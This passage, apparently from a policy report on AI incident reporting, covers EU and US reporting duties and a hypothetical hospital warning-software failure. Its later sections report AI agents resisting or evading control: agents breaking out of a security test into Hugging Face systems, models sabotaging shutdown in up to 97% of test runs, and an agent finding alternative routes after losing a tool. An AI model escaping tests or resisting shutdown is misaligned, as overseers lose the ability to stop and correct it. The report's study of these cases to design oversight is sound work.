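A two-day limit applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and to a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft, the breach must also be a serious incident in its own right.

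The investigation does not extend the reporting deadline, but the producer may send an incomplete report and finish it later. For example, if a power company does not know after two days whether the damage to its grid is permanent, the draft advises sending an initial report.

The third step is the weakest. An ambulance service can describe what happened to the caller, but it may have no access to the model and no staff who could investigate it, and it can hardly correct software it does not control. The service should therefore preserve its logs and state in the report which questions only the producer could answer.

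Many producers will have less to report under Article 73 than these steps suggest. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The warning software is probably a medical device, so the software company would report Thursday night's injury under medical device law instead. If the software systematically gave lower scores to patients from an ethnic minority, Article 73 could apply as well.

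A similar limit applies to producers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft applies it to AI systems in sectors such as water, gas and electricity, because EU laws on cybersecurity and critical services already require reports there. That seems to go too far. Those laws bind the power company, which is usually the operator, while the exception in Article 73 is for producers. The draft could therefore excuse an AI vendor from reporting most failures in a power grid, even if the vendor has no equivalent duty of its own. The two-day reporting deadline for critical infrastructure would then rarely apply.

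### Which EU duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Section 3 includes Article 26, which contains the operator's duty to report. That duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

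Article 73, which requires reports of serious incidents, is in a later chapter that the postponement does not mention. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates.

On the text alone, Article 73 does seem to have applied since August 2026. But it binds only producers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111 supports the central bank's view in practice, because it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now in use reached the market before that date. Producers therefore probably have no enforceable duty under Article 73 before December 2027, although a court could disagree.

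According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the test of whether a design has changed applies to each type and model of system. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt from the reporting duty for years if its producer never changed its design significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

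The Commission's guidance does not appear to be final either. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission's website still presented the text as a draft at the end of May. Parts of it are unfinished. One sentence on when to contact the bodies that certify products breaks off after "if:", and the 24-hour silence is the only entry in a list of signs that a producer is unreachable. Spain's AI authority has published its own guide, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

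| EU duty | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, to the national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
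| AI Act, Article 26 | Operators, to the producer and then to others, including the authority | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Producers, to the authority | 15, 10 or 2 days | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules begin |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a weakness, or one month after the 72-hour notice for an incident, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the law excludes medical devices and generally does not cover software that companies offer only as an online service. The warning software would probably be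 excluded as a medical device.

### An event without a clear harm

Article 55 covers the general-purpose models that the EU considers to carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

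The report mentioned in TNW's title concerned OpenAI's agents, which had taken over a disused German wiki and filled it with messages. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report but did not say under which provision.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report. Nobody had died, no critical infrastructure had failed, and a disused website full of messages falls well short of serious harm to property. TNW identifies a gap in the rules, because a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing the kind of harm that starts a reporting deadline.

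The code of practice partly closes this gap. Hennis points out that it mentions near misses three times, while the Act never mentions them. A company that has signed the code must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, but it does not have to report each near miss. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report doubtful cases.

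Another gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an unreleased research model, and TNW notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) nevertheless argues that the breach is reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the same breach shows the need for stronger duties to share information. The Commission can still ask questions when the duty to report is doubtful. By late November, it had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter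 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Duties in the United States

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both concern the most capable models, known as "frontier" models. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315, for developers of these models.

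An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition instead, so a developer can apply one definition in New York and California but still has to meet each state's deadline.

Older federal rules not written for AI can also apply to an AI failure. The breach notification rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to report the exposure of unprotected patient data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports about medical devices, and federal banking regulators require banks to report serious computer failures.

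| Duty | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
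| HIPAA breach rule | Hospital or health insurer; a contractor tells the hospital or insurer | The people affected and the federal health department; also the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | 60 days at most; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the department can receive a yearly report |
| FDA device rules, manufacturers | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 days; five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to the public |
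| FDA device rules, hospitals | Hospital | FDA and the manufacturer after a death; normally the manufacturer after a serious injury | Ten working days |
| Federal banking rule | Bank; a service provider tells the bank | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours for the bank; as soon as possible for the provider |

FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, a software vendor's commentary, describes the 72-hour limit as more demanding than European rules for developers. The limit is much shorter than the 15 days in Article 73, but longer than the two days for critical infrastructure and the 24-hour warning under the Cyber Resilience Act. The deadlines also start at different points. The federal banking deadline, for example, starts only when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, so a slow investigation can postpone it.

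If Hospital C were in the United States and the FDA regulated the warning software as a medical device, the larger AI firm would probably have nothing to report under SB 53. The hospital would have ten working days to tell the software company about Thursday's injury, and the software company would then have 30 days to tell the FDA. The software company would also have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Wednesday's near miss could meet that test. But the FDA does not require hospitals to report malfunctions that cause no death or serious injury, so the software company might never hear about Wednesday's near miss unless the nurse or the hospital told it.

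## How a failure report reaches those who can act on it

On Wednesday, the nurse at Hospital C caught the warning software's wrong score in time. If she told only the doctor, the software company had no reason to examine its product before the same fault contributed to lasting harm on Thursday night. A report on Wednesday would have had little more than a day to reach someone who could stop the software or warn the wards.

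Someone who notices a failure reports it to a colleague, who judges how serious it is. The system owner and the oversight committee then have to learn of it, followed by the producer, other operators and the people affected. Reports can get lost at every handover. If five people in a row each pass on nine reports out of ten, only 59% reach the end. A hospital can improve the odds that a report gets through by sending it to several people at once, such as the system owner, her deputy and the patient safety team.

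### Inside the hospital

To notice a failure, the nurse has to know that the software scored this patient and that the score was wrong. When an alarm is missing, she sees only a sick patient and may never think of the software. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper based on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, points out that patients and relatives are often the first to spot harm in hospitals. They can seldom do this with clinical AI, because most of it is invisible to them. Staff do not always know which of their tools contain AI either.

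Omissions are hard to see even when the output is on the screen. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a researcher, Ratwani, whose organisation evaluated AI-drafted notes and found several errors per patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information from the conversation, so a doctor checking them has to remember what was said to notice what is missing.

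Hospital leaders have only a rough idea of how often this happens. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people in charge of quality, safety, risk and compliance at hospitals. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, though Pennic says in one place that they were unsure whether any error had occurred and in another that they were unsure whether one had reached a patient. The survey covers only what these leaders had heard about, so it would not include errors that nobody reported.

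Once the nurse suspects a fault, she needs a quick way to report it. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-down button beside the output, which could automatically attach the patient, time, score and software version. The hospital should also put a button in the patient's record, so that she can report an alarm that failed to sound. Duke University's health system has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report, so staff don't need a second reporting system. Duke keeps a separate list of complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool that fits badly into the work.

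Someone then has to judge how serious the reported failure is, based on what harm occurred, what harm could have occurred and whether the fault is still there. At Duke, the usual safety review also includes a clinician who reviews AI events, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's clinical and technical owners. The reviewers record near misses as well as injuries.

It is better to grade a report by what could happen if the fault recurred at night, with nobody on a round, than by what happened this time. Grading by outcome is probably the most common mistake at this stage. Wednesday's patient came to no harm, so a busy reviewer might leave the report for the monthly meeting. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no standard severity scale for AI incidents, so each hospital has to write its own, and two hospitals may grade the same fault differently.

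The system owner needs the details of the case and of any similar ones. A single low score may be a miss that the software's design allows for, but three in two days involving the same abbreviation suggest a fault. One person has to receive all three reports to notice the pattern. If the reports go to the owner's personal inbox, nobody reads them while she is on leave. Joyce and colleagues therefore want hospitals to reassign these duties whenever staff change roles or leave. Serious reports should also go straight to the committee's chair, while the full committee needs the totals by tool, ward and severity. Duke shows such totals on dashboards for its AI governance, patient safety and quality committees.

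### Beyond the hospital

The hospital knows that the patient could not breathe, while the software company knows, or can find out, that a new language model came into use on Tuesday. Neither fact explains much without the other. To investigate, the company needs the wording of the note, the score, the time, the threshold and the version, with the patient's identity removed. A vague complaint that the alarms "seem off" will probably go to a help desk, which will find the servers running normally and close the case.

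Joyce and colleagues recommend a two-way channel in which the vendor announces changes that could affect safety and the hospital reports problems to people who can investigate them. The clinician or manager responsible for the tool should take part, because an IT department may not be able to explain why a score was wrong for a particular patient.

The software company may then have to contact the larger AI firm. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found a clearly described reporting channel in six. The other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but a small vendor with an urgent fault to report would have to look for them.

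Warning other operators is harder, because Hospital C may not know who else uses the software. The producer does know, but it could lose customers by warning them. A 1974 plane crash shows the danger of keeping a warning inside one company. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

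In American health care, ECRI can pass on such warnings. It has run a confidential network for reports about medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the network explicitly to AI errors, malfunctions and near misses. According to Pennic, ECRI's engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and contact the organisation that sent it. If other hospitals could be at risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, hospital leaders and regulators an alert with advice. A useful alert about the warning software would include the affected version and instructions for that night, such as checking every patient with breathing trouble by hand.

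The hospital should also tell the people affected, including the injured patient's family, what happened, what it has yet to find out and whom to call. Hospitals may hold back because they fear that an explanation will sound like an admission of fault, or because they are waiting to establish the cause. They don't need to wait for the cause if they say plainly what is still uncertain. Hospital C should also search its logs for every patient since Tuesday whose notes contained the abbreviation, and have someone examine those still on the wards.

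The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to notify patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care. This also helps failures get reported, because a daughter who knows that software is monitoring her father can ask why it raised no alarm.

Finally, other hospitals can learn from the case after the emergency is over. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry run by the American College of Radiology that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations, so nobody has to decide to report anything. It sends each organisation its own results and can detect trends that a single hospital would take much longer to see. However, the registry covers only some radiology tools, and an automatic feed would probably not include a nurse's observation that a patient was breathing badly.

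### A form that a nurse can complete

Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template for reports to an outside body. It allows for an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, linked by one number, so reporters can file before the facts are complete. They can mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They should describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining why.

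The template would still be a burden on a ward. It requires the model's name and version, which a nurse is unlikely to know, and doesn't offer "unknown" as an answer. It also requires the reporter's full name. It has no fields for severity, whether the fault is still active, or who has already heard about it, which are the facts a colleague needs first.

A hospital could split the form in two. The nurse would complete the first part in about a minute, and the system owner would add the rest. For Wednesday's near miss, the form might look like this:

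| Field | Entry | Completed by | In the template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did or failed to do | Low score and no alarm for a patient with laboured breathing | Nurse | Yes |
| Who was affected, and how | One patient, treated in time | Nurse | Yes |
| When someone detected it | Wednesday, 15:10 (known) | Nurse | Yes |
| Whether it could happen again today | Yes | Nurse | No |
| Contact for questions | Name, visible only to the safety team | Nurse | Yes, but without that limit |
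| When it started and ended | Start: Tuesday (estimated); end: unknown | System owner | Yes |
| Product, model and version | Copied from the log | System owner | Yes |
| Intended and actual use | Ward warnings, used as intended | System owner | Yes |
| Links to other systems | Another company's language model reads the notes | System owner | Yes |
| Suspected factors | Model or data; not confirmed | System owner | Yes |
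| Worst likely result if it recurs | Death | Safety reviewer | No |
| Action taken and people told | Extra checks on the ward; software company told at 16:00 | System owner | No |

The template also has fields for the type of harm, economic damage, the model's architecture and its known limitations. The software company can supply the last two. A hospital that required them before accepting a report would receive very few reports.

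### Why people stay silent

Most harm in hospitals never enters a reporting system, with or without AI. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the event as something to report. ECRI ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth among the most pressing patient safety concerns for 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*.

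A nurse who reports a missed alarm may also be revealing that she had not looked at the patient for three hours, so she has good reason to worry about how her manager will read the report. ECRI recommends a "just culture", in which the employer does not punish honest mistakes but still deals with reckless behaviour. In practice, managers should keep these reports out of appraisals, and someone other than the nurse's own manager should handle complaints of reprisal. Whistleblower law offers limited help, because the EU's directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and a nurse who reports a strange score usually isn't accusing anyone of a breach.

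The effort of reporting is easier to reduce. TechTarget (2026) reports that ECRI blames underreporting partly on overly complex reporting systems. The short form and the button remove much of this complexity. Staff also need to know which of their tools contain AI, but they should be able to send a report even when they don't.

Doubt about the cause is a better reason not to report a failure. The nurse may decide that Wednesday's score was one of the misses that the software makes by design. She cannot tell whether it was, and the hospital should not expect her to. Hospital C has only about two such misses a month, so someone can look at every one. A large hospital would have to group them and look for patterns.

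Companies and hospitals also keep quiet for commercial reasons. A vendor may not want its rivals to hear of a fault, and a hospital may not want patients to. Some contracts for health software used to forbid customers from discussing its defects publicly. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 barred developers of certified health record software from restricting what customers say about safety problems. An AI vendor outside that certification scheme could still include such a clause, so a hospital should strike it before signing.

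Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider protecting organisations from liability when they share information about AI failures. This could make hospitals more open with one another but could also keep evidence from an injured patient. American law already has a compromise for general safety reports. Analysis that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation is confidential, while the original medical records remain available to a court. The logs of an AI system should count as original records.

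Many people stop reporting because they never hear back. In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier, named by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. A short answer would often be enough. A nurse who hears "We checked the log, and the software misread an abbreviation" learns that her report was useful, and if she hears "This was an expected miss", she at least knows that someone looked.

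### Reporting to an independent body

After the Dulles crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, began to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million.

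A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on it. Analysts can call to ask for details. They then remove the name and return the identifying part of the form, which the reporter can keep as proof of filing. NASA alerts those who can correct urgent hazards and publishes lessons in a newsletter and a public database. If the FAA later learns of the event by other means, it will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

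The scheme addresses people's fear of reporting by separating the report from the regulator and giving the reporter something in return. It also lets analysts ask the reporter questions before removing their name, which they couldn't do if the form were entirely anonymous.

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals send confidential, "blinded" reports, which identify neither the hospital nor the patient, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. Events worth reporting include unsafe recommendations, biased results and a large drop in performance after an update. The two organisations advise hospitals to use existing channels where they can, such as patient safety organisations, and the FDA's channel if the tool is a regulated medical device. The coalition is also planning a registry for health AI.

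The organisation that receives a report can hide the hospital's name, but it has to keep the product and version, or nobody can act on the warning. Small hospitals are harder to disguise. If only one rural hospital in a region uses the software, a description of its night shift may be enough to identify it.

Hospitals also have less to gain than pilots, because the guidance offers them nothing comparable to a waived penalty. Its stated reason for keeping the scheme voluntary is to avoid regulation that could hold back innovation, which suits the technology companies in the coalition. A voluntary scheme can still collect useful warnings, but the hospitals with the most to hide will send it the fewest reports. A blinded report may also take weeks to produce a lesson, so Hospital C would still have to call the software company on Wednesday.

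### Human reports and automatic monitors

The best figures on whether better automatic monitoring could make human reports unnecessary come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in services that give customers access to large AI models. People reported 38.3% of these incidents and automatic monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

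The researchers give two reasons for the difference. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older kinds of service. Such monitors can detect a slow or broken connection but have more trouble detecting a bad answer from a service that is running normally. Customers often discover these failures first. Of the serious incidents the researchers examined closely, 14.5% were of this kind. The fault at Hospital C would be too, since the software produced its score on time but the score was wrong.

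Human reports of generative AI incidents were also less likely to be false alarms, at 6.6% compared with 11.0% for monitor alerts. But human reports took longer to resolve. Engineers had to move 14.3% of them to another team, compared with roughly 9% of monitor alerts, which often name the affected service and link to a troubleshooting guide. A hospital can add similar detail to human reports by having the form automatically attach the log and the system owner's name.

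The 38.3% of incidents found by people includes those found by engineers as well as customers, so outsiders found a smaller share. The incidents come from one company and mostly concern slow services and failed installations rather than injuries. The services were young, and monitoring may have improved since 2024. The study also covers only recorded incidents, so it leaves out failures that neither a person nor a monitor noticed. The figure supports Sidhu and colleagues' argument that automatic detection is not enough, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of its own failures nurses will have to find.

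### Why public incidents say little about monitoring

Very few of the failures that become public seem to have been found internally. Of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues coded, all but 24 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. On monitoring, 87.5% of the 24 were rated at least partly compliant, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues call this gap their most consequential finding and suggest that organisations start with internal monitoring. That may be good advice, but the gap is weak evidence for it.

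The organisation seemed to have at least some monitoring in 21 of the 24 incidents found internally and in about 24 of the 456 found by outsiders. Outsiders therefore found slightly more than half of the incidents where there seemed to be some monitoring.

The circularity mentioned earlier is a bigger problem. How someone detected an incident counted towards its monitoring score, so the score partly includes the factor used to explain it. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test cannot correct for this overlap.

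The word "compliant" is also misleading. The study rated the companies against three sets of rules, of which only the EU's data protection law was in force and binding. The EU's monitoring duty did not yet bind the companies, and the NIST framework is voluntary. For 92.2% of the incidents that the data protection law covered, the public record contained too little evidence to judge compliance.

Public databases also miss failures that companies repair quietly, which can make the companies' own monitoring look less effective than it is. Suppose companies find 900 of 1,000 failures and repair nearly all of them quietly, so that only ten appear in the news. Outsiders find the other 100, and 50 of those appear in the news. A public database would then contain 60 incidents, of which the companies found 17%, although they had found 90% of all failures. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias,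 and also that the few organisations that disclose what they found may be unusually well run. The data still show how much the public record depends on outsiders, which is a good reason to give users and patients somewhere to report.

### More reports, fewer failures

Suppose all these measures work and the number of reports about the warning software doubles. The health authority might conclude that the software is getting worse. The number of reports depends on three things:

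reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report.

Here are four invented years, all for the same product:

| | Patients scored | Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Next year, if better software spreads to more hospitals | 400,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Next year, if reporting gets easier | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 20% | 40 |
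| Next year, if the software gets worse | 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 | 10% | 40 |

Failure reports could double over the next year for different reasons. One is that four times as many patients use the software, in which case the failure rate has halved even though twice as many patients experience a failure. A hospital deciding whether to keep the software should look mainly at the rate, while a regulator also has to consider the total.

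Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, says that the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field is not knowing how often AI systems are used. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Nearly all large American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences. Vendors do not publish the number, and employers are not required to.

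Hospitals have better records, but they first have to decide what to count. Santoro considers three possibilities: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose the software's failures harm 12 patients a year at Hospital C, which admits 6,000 patients and gets 684 alarms. If the software scores each patient hourly for three days, it produces 432,000 scores. The failure rate is then 0.003% per score, 1.8% per alarm or 0.2% per patient. A vendor will probably prefer the first figure. Counting alarms is flawed here because missed patients trigger no alarm for a clinician to respond to, so they would count as failures but not as uses. For this software, the number of patients seems the fairest basis.

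An average rate can also hide a much higher failure rate in a smaller group of patients, so Santoro wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Even a perfectly accurate rate would not show that the AI caused the harm, because some of the harmed patients would have come to harm without it. To find out, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with the software to similar patients treated without it.

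Even if Hospital C knows how often the software is used, it still needs to know what share of failures staff report. It can estimate this by checking the records itself. Once a month, someone lists every patient who deteriorated and looks up whether the software raised an alarm in time. If these checks find 24 misses in a year and staff reported three, the hospital heard about one in eight. If staff report six the following year and the checks still find 24, the number of reports has doubled because staff are reporting more of the misses, not because the software has got worse.

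## Stopping a failing system and restarting it

An incident report protects people only if someone acts on it. Containment means limiting the harm from a failure by restricting, isolating or stopping the system. An operator usually has several milder options than switching the system off, though only the producer can carry out some of them.

### From a warning to a shutdown

| Measure | Who can usually take it | What it may break |
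|---|---|---|
| Warn users | System owner, senior staff or producer | Very little, but people may miss or forget the warning |
| Require human approval | Operator | Speed, and attention to other work |
| Remove permissions | Operator for its own accounts, producer for the product's functions | Tasks that need the permission, including half-finished ones |
| Return to an earlier version | Producer or upstream model supplier | Later repairs, and the fit with newer data |
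| Isolate the system | Operator's IT staff or a cloud company | Other systems that use its output |
| Switch it off | Operator, producer or upstream model supplier, sometimes on the orders of an authority or court | Everything the system did, and any protection that depended on it |

A warning is the fastest measure. Hospital C could tell its wards within minutes not to trust low scores for patients with breathing trouble. But the warning also has to reach the night shift, and it helps only if nurses can recognise the patients it concerns.

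Human approval suits systems that act, such as one that orders drugs, because a pharmacist can check each order. It hardly suits the warning software. If 6,000 patients a year are each scored hourly for three days, someone would have to approve nearly 1,200 scores a day. There is also nothing to approve when the software fails to raise an alarm.

Removing a permission takes away one ability and leaves the rest. The software company could stop the software from using nurses' notes, so that it calculates scores from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results alone. This is safe only if the company has tested the software in that form. The operator of an AI agent can cancel the agent's password for a particular service. Perez warns that an agent that loses one tool may retry or find another route, so the operator has to check which other routes exist.

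Going back to an earlier version restores a system the hospital already knows, including its old faults. This may be impossible if the company that supplies the underlying model has retired the old one. Microsoft's internal AI standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would undo a release and how long that would take to reach everyone. A hospital could ask its software company for the same information before signing a contract.

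Isolation cuts a system's connections but leaves it running, so investigators can watch the fault without exposing patients to it. The victim of a failing system can sometimes isolate it from the outside, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it stopped an intrusion without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. Isolation can also disrupt other systems. In Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, isolating System A would cut off the risk ratings that set System C's alarm thresholds.

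Sometimes a producer can repair a system while people keep using it. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas because of Autosteer, a steering aid. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions for drivers, and the cars stayed on the road.

An operator need not try these measures in order. If a fault could soon kill someone and nobody knows how far it extends, the hospital should begin with a severe measure and relax it as it learns more. Mild measures are better for faults with known limits, such as one misread abbreviation.

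### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop button is of little use until institutions have decided what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, the danger is visible and no expertise is needed. People can still fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two events are weak evidence, but they suggest that people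 need to be told they are allowed to stop a machine.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model supplier stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power stops the local equipment but can damage the logs. None of these halts can undo an email already sent or a payment already made.

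Some agents also interfere with attempts to stop them. Perez cites experiments in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a test built from ordinary situations, the rate was about 16%. Both figures come from artificial tests, so neither measures how often agents resist shutdown in actual use. They are still a good reason to place the stop in controls the agent cannot change, rather than in an instruction to the agent.

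**Who may stop the system.** After a refinery fire in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit to order one. A hospital could adopt the same split, as long as someone authorized to order a stop is always on duty. Commands sent over a network need an identity check. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A physical button beside a machine should work without such a check, because the person nearest to it in an emergency may be a visitor or a child.

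In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in Texas, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and a gas leak killed four workers. Staff on a ward where six in seven alarms are false could easily explain away a real fault in the same way. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence will make it stop the system. It can also treat a missing signal as a warning, as Victorian railways did. A train driver who ran over a small explosive charge, placed on the track as a warning, had to assume danger if no further signal followed. If the hospital tests its software every morning with invented notes, it should count a morning without a result as a failed test.

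Knowledge about a failure is split between the hospital, where a nurse can see that a patient cannot breathe, and the software company, which knows which version produced the score. EU law will require the hospital to suspend a system it has reason to think is risky, but the company writes the instructions and holds the test results. Perez proposes giving operators such as the hospital access to the company's testing procedures, and requiring the authority to decide within a fixed period after an operator sends credible evidence.

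The person who raises the alarm also needs to be told that it worked. In 2013 passengers pulled the alarm on a London Underground train that was filling with smoke. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so. They noticed little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

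Private institutions made 76 of the 241 stops, usually by withdrawing their own products. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began to post racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41. Infrastructure firms, such as cloud companies and online platforms, made 34. Technical means built into the system, which most people would call a "kill switch", accounted for only 32, or 13%.

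Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classed 340 as cases where a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but 506 lacked the authority to carry out or compel one and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors, but no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall is an example of missing technology, because it could not reliably detect the danger in time.

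The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The last row applies more to cars than to office software. Of the 30 agentic cases without the necessary technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

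Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules he had fixed beforehand and with his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and corrected five, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. The error rate for the whole set is probably lower, because he had chosen mostly difficult cases.

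Much of the coders' disagreement was about companies that could have switched off their own system but had no legal duty to. One coder might call the stop available and another call it absent because nobody could compel it. The 506 cases therefore do not show that staff at these companies were waiting for permission.

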